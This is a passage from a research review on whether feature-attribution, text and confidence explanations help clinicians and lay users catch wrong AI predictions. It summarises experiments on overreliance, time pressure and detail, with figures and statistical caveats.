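Most of the harm came from the recommendation. The remaining fall of 0.036 was not statistically significant, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published intervals, from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03. The experiment therefore gives no sign that feature-based explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice, and it can't determine whether they made things worse.

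Neither the explanations nor the correctness of the advice had a significant effect on clinicians' confidence, which does not fit the view that explanations make people more confident. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated their confidence at 3.60 after a wrong recommendation without an explanation and 3.67 after one with a feature-based explanation.

Failing to follow correct recommendations lowered these clinicians' scores much more than following incorrect ones did. Anyone who always chose the recommended drug would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who saw the recommendations scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without them. Even when the recommendation was right, they averaged only 0.384 out of 1, and no explanation significantly raised that score.

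Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media and relied on self-reported knowledge, so these groups may differ in other ways.

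### A model that looked at the wrong thing

A feature attribution should be most useful when the model relies on something irrelevant, like the application number in the loan example. In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

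Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

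| Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model made clinicians much less accurate, and explanations recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy. That gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or none of it. Clinicians with explanations were still much less accurate than clinicians without any AI, so the explanations were not an adequate safeguard.

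The result also fits poorly with the persuasion view. If explanations had mainly made the predictions more convincing, they should have further reduced accuracy with the biased model. Instead, their estimated effect on accuracy was positive, and the interval rules out a large reduction. This experiment best fits the view that explanations add little.

A highlighted bone on an X-ray may be a poor test of whether clinicians can spot a bad reason for a prediction. The highlight shows which part of the image influenced the model, and the clinician has to work out that the bone matters because it indicates the patient's age. A SHAP chart of a model that used age directly would have a bar labeled "age". That would be easier to read but might raise less suspicion, because older patients do get pneumonia and heart failure more often. A clinician would have to notice that the bar was too long, which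 is much harder than noticing a bar that should not be there.

### Differences between individual clinicians

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations change little for anyone, or that they help some clinicians and harm others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues looked at individual responses in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The participants judged by eye how many days into a pregnancy an ultrasound image of a fetal head had been taken. This was unfamiliar because they normally take measurements.

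Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages held at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, with a model's estimate in the second, and with its estimate and an explanation in the third. The explanation used heat maps and image comparisons to show that part of the scan looked like part of a scan in the training data. The method was not SHAP. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

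The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second fall was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when the researchers added heat maps, with no significant difference between the last two.

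Individually, six sonographers became more accurate when they got explanations and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from a 7.1-day fall in error to a 4.6-day rise. The participant who improved most agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. That participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

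Some of this variation is probably noise. Suppose that a person's error varies by about 15 days from image to image, which is close to the figure for the model. The change in their average error between two stages of 65 images then has a 95% margin of up to about

$$1.96\times15\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{65}}\approx5.2\text{ days}$$

The margin is smaller if the same images are hard each time. Three participants improved by more than 5.2 days, and none got worse by that much. This is better evidence that explanations helped some people than that they harmed others. But practice could account for some of the improvement, because participants always saw the explanations last.

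Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). Pafla and colleagues found the opposite, but their AI was wrong half the time, so being persuaded often led to mistakes. The ultrasound model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, far smaller than the sonographers' own, so being persuaded usually made their estimates more accurate. The participant whose agreement with the model doubled became more accurate by deferring to it on nearly every image, which doesn't show that they learned to spot its mistakes.

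Nicolson and colleagues also measured how often participants relied on the model appropriately, meaning that they moved towards its estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and did not when it was further away. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, but the change was not significant. Confidence rose slightly at each stage, from 3.18 to 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, while trust in the model did not change significantly.

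None of the information collected beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, only a very strong relationship would have shown up. A hospital could not use these results to decide which staff should get explanations.

### Skin diagnosis by lay users and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both lay users and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The work, by researchers at MIT, Columbia and other institutions, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

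The 623 lay users looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. No group saw SHAP, but the heat map is also a kind of feature attribution.

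| What lay users saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With text from a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

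Because there were only two possible answers, these changes mean that all four versions made participants more likely to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. The heat map added less than a point to either effect. The text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and 6.5 points when it was wrong, and the 6.5-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035). For lay users, the persuasion view describes the text's effect well, while the heat map added little to the effect of the prediction itself.

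Text explanations still gave the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Over 12 photographs, adding text to the AI's prediction led to about 0.48 more right answers when the AI was correct and about 0.13 more mistakes when it was wrong. The text would do more harm than good overall if an extra mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as an extra right answer did good. This is quite possible with cancer, especially since most of the overall improvement from AI came from recognising harmless moles.

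The text was persuasive even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, low-quality text improved lay users' accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described signs that were not there and more often applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features. For example, it treated the uneven shape of an unusual but harmless mole as a sign of melanoma. A lay user would find that error hard to spot.

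When the AI was wrong, text explanations also weakened the link between how confident lay users were and whether they were right. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people using the language model's explanations were more confident in their wrong answers.

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with 445 skin diseases to choose from. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rose by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone, at 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 with the language model's text. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

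Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, because they benefited whether or not the AI was right. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis has relied on it too much, but their score stays at zero. A better measure would be how often physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis.

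The resilience may also have come partly from reluctance to follow the AI at all. Physicians with AI put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 79%. So when the AI was right, the physicians put the right diagnosis first at most about 42% of the time.

Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task is a fairer test of expertise. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors. This supports the idea that professional knowledge protects people from bad explanations. Digital Health Insights reports that text explanations also made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely. The explanations had the opposite effect on lay users when the AI was wrong. Physicians can compare the description of a rash with many rashes they have seen, which lay users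 may be unable to do.

The protection had limits. Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving an answer. Seeing it first led both laypeople and physicians to do worse when the AI was wrong, and physicians were especially likely to defer to the AI when this early suggestion came with a text explanation. Clinical software often shows its output before the clinician has made a judgment.

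### Telling right recommendations from wrong ones

Reviews of the clinical research find that results on trust are as mixed as results on accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies from before April 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

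One of those studies, by Naiseh and colleagues, asked 41 medical practitioners about chemotherapy prescriptions and compared several types of explanation with no explanation. Practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. In earlier interviews by the same team, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations because they seemed redundant or slowed the decision. Others misunderstood them or consulted them only to confirm a judgment they had already made. In all these cases, even an accurate explanation would not help them find the model's mistakes.

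Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected how well clinicians performed with AI.

| Effect of explanations on performance | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Better | 5 |
| No effect found | 6 |
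| Worse | 2 |

Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one and treats an uncertain result as if it showed no effect. For example, the confidence interval in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues included a useful benefit. Even so, the count makes a large and consistent benefit unlikely.

The more informative results are reported separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. In two studies, explanations made clinicians accept more of the correct advice. In three, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the AI was wrong, because clinicians accepted more of its errors. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing the explanation for a wrong recommendation, which is the intended effect. But lower trust prevents an error only if the clinician also rejects the recommendation.

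Clinicians as a group can, to some extent, tell good advice from bad. They agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and in two studies experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. But experts also tended to trust AI less in general, so they may have accepted fewer errors because they accepted less advice overall, without being better at recognising errors. Jackson and colleagues conclude that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell which recommendations to trust, and that explanations did not consistently solve this.

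These studies are weaker evidence of how clinicians would use SHAP over months of real work. Twenty-nine of the 45 used images or video, where explanations usually highlight part of a picture, and only two took place in real clinical settings. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so none could show whether clinicians learn to recognise a particular model's mistakes from its explanations.

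## What time pressure and extra detail do to error-catching

Fraud analysts and clinicians often have to decide quickly, but participants in most experiments so far could take as long as they liked. A common worry is that complex explanations fail under time pressure because users don't have time to read them.

People with no deadline may still choose to spend only a few seconds on an explanation, and some explanations contain so much detail that even a careful reader misses what matters. A bank could relieve time pressure by giving its loan officers fewer applications a day, but that won't help if they skip the chart anyway, or if a crowded chart distracts them from an odd entry in the application.

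### Working against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used logic puzzles to test the effect of a deadline. Online participants chose medicines for sick aliens, using each alien's symptoms and a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best but still effective one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 point for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was not the best one.

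In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some had two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The timers put pressure on them, but they could carry on after the 60 seconds ran out.

| What participants saw | Average score, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
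| AI's advice from the start | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI's advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice from the start, the timers raised overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.008), but the average score barely fell. Scores fell far more among people who worked alone. Accepting more of the advice did little harm to the average because someone who always followed it would have scored about 0.70.

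At these speeds, someone who saw the advice from the start would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with timers, compared with about 16 without them. They would earn about 22 points instead of 12, but would also accept about seven imperfect recommendations instead of three.

The first experiment, with 159 people, was less clear. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and overreliance on advice shown from the start was 56% with timers and 51% without (p = 0.13). People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, which made the blocks without timers a poor comparison, so Swaroop and colleagues used separate groups in the second experiment.

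Time pressure can make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people answered alone, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. Perhaps people who are short of time keep the first answer they had, which would be the model's if the screen opened with its risk score.

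In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency of people to stay too close to the first number or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Forty-seven online participants predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to create errors that participants should have been able to catch.

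Participants accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect of the extra 15 seconds runs from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Extra time did not seem to help participants catch the AI's own mistakes. Of the 36 predictions they saw, 15 were wrong. The researchers had deliberately reversed eight of these, and the other seven were the AI's own mistakes. On the 28 unaltered cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Even if all those disagreements had been on wrong predictions, participants would have caught only about 40% of the AI's own mistakes.

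It is also unclear whether anchoring was the cause. Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a formula. In a simplified version, where passing and failing seem equally likely beforehand, a person's odds that the student passed are

$$\text{odds}=E^{\alpha}\times A^{\beta}$$

where $E$ is the odds suggested by the student's details and $A$ the odds suggested by the AI's prediction. Someone who weighs both correctly has $\alpha=\beta=1$. An anchored person has a $\beta$ above 1.

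The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. If it predicted that a student would fail, $A$ was 0.15/0.85. An unbiased person who believed the 85% figure would predict a pass only if the student's details alone made them more than 85% sure of one. Someone with a $\beta$ of 1.5 would have to be more than 93% sure. So even without anchoring, people could reasonably have accepted many of the wrong predictions. Extra time could also have helped simply by letting them read more of the ten facts, making $E$ more informative. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because nobody in it worked without the AI.

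In a second experiment, with 479 people, extra time made little difference by itself. One group had about 18 seconds for every case, while another had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. When the AI was both unsure and wrong, the first group got 36.4% of cases right and the second 37.5%. People who had the varied timing and also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high" got 43.8% right, though it is unclear from this design how much of that gain came from the label alone.

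People who had 25 seconds per case and no AI got 61.8% of those same cases right. Most of the harm therefore came from seeing a wrong prediction, and having 25 seconds to think did not prevent it.

Neither study used feature attributions, so applying either result to SHAP is an inference. Rastogi and colleagues showed a prediction and, in one group, a confidence label. Swaroop and colleagues explained every recommendation with a single intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that linked the alien's visible symptoms to the medicine. Participants could check this symptom against the rules, which is more than a SHAP chart usually allows. But explanations for second-best medicines, which made up half of the imperfect recommendations, would also pass this check. No group in that study saw recommendations alone, so it cannot show whether the explanations reduced the harm from the timers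 or added to it.

### Choosing not to look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (August 2025), set out to compare formats of explanation and assumed that people would read them. The 283 online participants included in the analysis each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. They answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15. Some saw no explanation. Others saw how much each input counted, as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. The bar chart and the text used SHAP values. The highlights came from an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and then created explanations to fit them.

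Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The median time for the final answer was 5.9 seconds, including reading the prediction and clicking a choice.

In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it may seem, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. In general, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. That fits the cost-benefit argument, since reading an explanation seems hardly worth the effort when the AI already agrees.

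But people and models sometimes make the same mistake, and if people skip the explanation whenever they agree with the model, such mistakes are very hard to catch. When participants' answers matched the AI's, they abandoned them in only 0.68% of cases.

Taking longer did not clearly help either. Compared with people who saw no explanation, participants took 3.2 times as long with the SHAP bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. When the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the chart and 6.5 times as high with the text. These estimates are very imprecise (95% intervals 1.2 to 20.7 and 2.0 to 21.7), but both suggest that explanations made people more willing to change their minds.

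Across all conditions, participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Some subgroups showed almost none:

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| SHAP text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
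| SHAP text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The first two rows fit the persuasion view, and the third is more encouraging. However, Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences statistically or plan any of this analysis in advance. The group without explanations also took part in the earlier round, with a different AI, so its differences from the SHAP groups could partly reflect other changes between the rounds.

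In the study, final answers that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on harder cases, so this does not show that reading made them less accurate. But a short viewing time alone is poor evidence that someone is doing the job badly.

### When people can see inside the model

Extra detail can also cause problems even when people have no deadline. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first three, the model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula and how much each feature added to the price, while others saw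 only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the model's predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons were the same whichever display participants saw.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. It therefore priced an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would notice that the price was too high.

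People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003), so they were worse at correcting the error. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. People who saw the two-feature formula were better than everyone else at predicting what the model would say about ordinary apartments, but this understanding did not help them catch its errors. They also followed its predictions on those apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

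The third experiment found no such harm from the formula. This time, participants had estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that this had made people notice the odd apartments. They also suspected that the formula had overloaded participants in the first two experiments with information and distracted them from the bathrooms.

They tested this idea in a fourth experiment by warning half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the formula again made people worse at correcting inflated prices. With the warning, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

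The harm is well established for this task because it appeared in three large preregistered experiments. It is less clear that information overload causes it. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two numbers are not much to take in. In the earlier experiments, the number of features also had no strong effect on whether people corrected the errors. The formula may instead have made the high price seem justified, much as irrelevant detail made people trust the discriminatory bar-exam model. A warning would help whichever explanation is right.

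Overload fits better with some of the other results. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst at predicting the model's output and least accurate at pricing ordinary apartments. This finding came from an unplanned analysis.

A SHAP chart would show something different from the formula. For a model like this, which multiplies each input by a fixed amount and adds up the results, the random-baseline version of SHAP gives each feature the value

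$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the amount per unit, $x_i$ is the apartment's own value and $\bar{x}_i$ is the average. Suppose the average apartment has 1.5 bathrooms. The formula shows $350,000 per bathroom for every apartment, but the SHAP bar would be −$175,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and +$525,000 for one with three. The long bar might draw attention to the odd feature, as the warning did, or it might make the price seem justified. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test this, so their result does not show that SHAP charts hide unusual cases.

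### The time and effort that detail takes

Longer explanations take longer to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), online participants checked whether a recommended meal or medicine followed from an explanation, which was a set of rules two, six or ten lines long. Each additional line added about 3.8 seconds in the meal version and 3.3 in the medicine version. Going from two lines to ten took people an extra 26 to 30 seconds, longer than Rastogi and colleagues ever allowed for a whole decision.

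Accuracy fell only slightly as the rules got longer. Participants had no deadline and were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, so they could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), predicts that explanations that slowed participants down would make them less accurate under a time limit. The prediction is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it.

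This kind of check would also not help with SHAP. In the 2018 experiments, half the recommendations did not follow from the rules, but the numbers on a complete SHAP chart always add up to the model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

Mental effort is harder to measure than time. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) tried to reduce the effort of reading charts of additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. These charts often show a curve for each feature, and *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) notes that kinks in the curves can make them more demanding to read. COGAM estimates how many visual "chunks" a reader has to take in and simplifies the curves to reduce that number.

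NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* reports that the researchers matched their estimates of these chunks to people's reading times, then compared COGAM with simpler and more detailed charts. The article says COGAM reduced mental load. The tests it describes measured how well people remembered an explanation and applied it to new cases, which is closer to comprehension than to error-catching.

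Abdul and colleagues also report that the simplest charts took the least effort to read but came from the least accurate models, while the most detailed charts came from the most accurate ones. Someone using a simpler model might therefore read its chart more easily but have more errors to catch. SHAP avoids this trade-off because a designer can simplify the chart without changing the model, by showing only the longest bars. However, an omitted bar may be the one that would have looked wrong to the reader.

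### Complex explanations with a deadline

Even if deadlines and detail each make people miss more errors, it does not follow that complex explanations are particularly bad under time pressure. For that, detail would have to do more harm with a deadline than without one. An experiment could test this by giving people a simple or a detailed explanation, with or without a deadline, and measuring overreliance in each of the four groups:

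$$\text{extra harm}=(O_{\text{detailed}}-O_{\text{simple}})_{\text{deadline}}-(O_{\text{detailed}}-O_{\text{simple}})_{\text{no deadline}}$$

Suppose that without a deadline, people accept 40% of wrong predictions with a simple chart and 45% with a detailed one, a difference of 5 points. If a deadline raises these figures to 50% and 55%, the difference is still 5 points, so the extra harm is zero and the bank gains no more from simplifying its charts for busy officers than for anyone else. If the figures rise to 50% and 70%, the difference is 20 points, so the extra harm is 15 points.

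Swaroop and colleagues varied the time pressure but used only one kind of explanation, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the detail without setting a deadline. Their results make the combined claim plausible, but neither study tested it. Testing it would take a large experiment. With 50 people in each of the four groups and four wrong predictions per person, the margin of error on the extra harm would be about 14 percentage points, and differences between people would widen it.

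Some parts of the claim are better supported than others. There is moderate evidence that a deadline increases overreliance when people see the advice from the start, but it comes from lay users doing puzzles and student predictions, and the effect may reverse when people answer before seeing the advice. One exploratory study provides direct evidence that people often choose to skim SHAP explanations, but it gives no sign that reading for longer would have helped them catch errors. The evidence is strongest that seeing a model's inner workings can make people miss its large mistakes, but the model was a formula for apartment prices, and information overload is only one possible reason for the effect.

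A deadline could also make people ignore a SHAP chart. They would then be about as likely to accept a wrong prediction as people who saw no chart. They would catch fewer errors if the chart had been helping them, and more if it had been making them too confident in the model.

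## Whether plain text, confidence scores or forced reflection work better

If SHAP charts do little to help people catch errors, the chart format may be the problem, or explaining a prediction may not lead people to check it. Researchers have tested alternatives that put the explanation into words, show a confidence score, or make users think before they accept an answer.

The evidence is strongest for making users think first, which in a 2021 experiment significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. Written explanations seem to have helped people correct errors on law-school questions, but in other experiments they made no difference or made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Confidence scores clearly affect which predictions people follow, but there is only weak evidence that they help people catch more errors.

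### Putting the chart into words

A language model can turn SHAP values into sentences. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends ChatGPT the values, the chart and background information, such as plain names for the features. Five laypeople and two doctors tried it with a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests.

| Average rating of understandability, from 1 to 5 | SHAP chart | Chart with generic text | Chart with text that uses the background information |
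|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (5) | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors (2) | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The seven laypeople clearly preferred having text, but they are too few to show how much others would benefit. The study also did not test whether they understood the model or could spot a wrong prediction. The lenders in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues also felt they understood a SHAP display until they took a test.

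The text can also make a prediction more believable by adding claims that are not in the chart. For one patient, the liver enzyme GGT raised the predicted risk by 0.20. ChatGPT wrote that the patient's level pointed to possible liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The model's inputs were blood tests and demographic details, so the prediction was not based on alcohol use.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues tested whether such narratives help readers notice unreliable predictions in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026). Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and judged forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They always saw the forecasting model's inputs, SHAP values and usual error. In some conditions, they also saw a narrative that one of the two language models had written from this information.

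In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the inputs by making recent electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges had to classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable.

| Forecasts judged reliable | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Intact inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted inputs | 70.0% | 85.0% |

Adding the narrative therefore cut correct detection of unreliable forecasts from 30% to 15%. The judges were not clearly worse at telling the two kinds of forecast apart. Without narratives, the odds that they called a forecast reliable were about eight times as high for intact inputs as for corrupted ones:

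$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.70/0.30}\approx8$$

The same ratio was about ten with narratives. The narratives seem to have made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable, as expected under the persuasion view.

In another experiment, some judges saw a narrative about a different week. Their average confidence was 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.95 with the right narrative and 3.81 with none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the increase from the mismatched narratives was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

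None of this is direct evidence about people. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent text might sway people even more, but a person might notice that a household was using strangely little electricity in January. Every condition included SHAP values, so the fall from 30% to 15% measures the effect of adding a narrative to SHAP, not of replacing the chart with text.

The closest evidence from people, the experiment with 63 clinicians, does not show how such text affects their response to wrong advice.

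### Text and images in radiology

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge whether an AI had correctly identified a problem on chest X-rays. The participants had learned to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

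Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text therefore led to more overreliance than either alternative, but these results do not show that heat maps or the combination were better than no explanation.

Text explanations did the clearest harm, compared with no explanation, when they were mostly accurate but accompanied a wrong diagnosis. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI. An explanation can correctly describe what is on an X-ray and still contain the wrong conclusion. The text in the dermatology study was similarly persuasive to lay users.

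Participants nevertheless ranked text as the best format on average and heat maps as the worst, below having no explanation. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made them equally accurate. A hospital that chose a format by asking its staff would probably pick text.

Participants did better with the combined formats than with no explanation when correct advice came with a sound explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, they seemed to do worse with the combined formats than with no explanation, although this difference was borderline (p = 0.06). A doctor at work would not know whether the two matched.

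*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of writing the explanation in a trial that gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The plain format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the third explained a single diagnosis step by step.

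| Format | GPT-4's main diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations followed these errors about as often as those given the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures support a benefit over the list of five, but not over the plain diagnosis.

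The step-by-step group was still 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the plain diagnosis. Some of that advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4's diagnoses were more accurate when it was asked to reason step by step. The group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step explanations.

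The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors routinely compare possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists treat the five as a complete set and stop considering anything else. The formats produced errors on different cases, so some of the gap between 30% and 80% could also be because some errors were harder to spot.

### What a confidence score can do

A confidence score estimates how likely a prediction is to be right. It doesn't explain the prediction, but a loan officer could use it to decide which applications to check most carefully.

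In an invented example, a model classifies 100 loan applications. It gives 60 predictions with high confidence, 54 of them correct, and 40 with low confidence, 26 of them correct. A loan officer accepts the high-confidence predictions and judges the other 40 applications without the model's help, with 65% accuracy whether or not the model is right.

| | Accepts every prediction | Judges the unsure cases alone |
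|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught, of 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Right predictions rejected, of 80 | 0 | 9 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The score helps the officer catch nearly half of the errors, but overall accuracy does not change because the officer is no better than the model on the unsure cases and would need to get more than 65% of them right to improve it. The officer also misses the six errors among the confident predictions.

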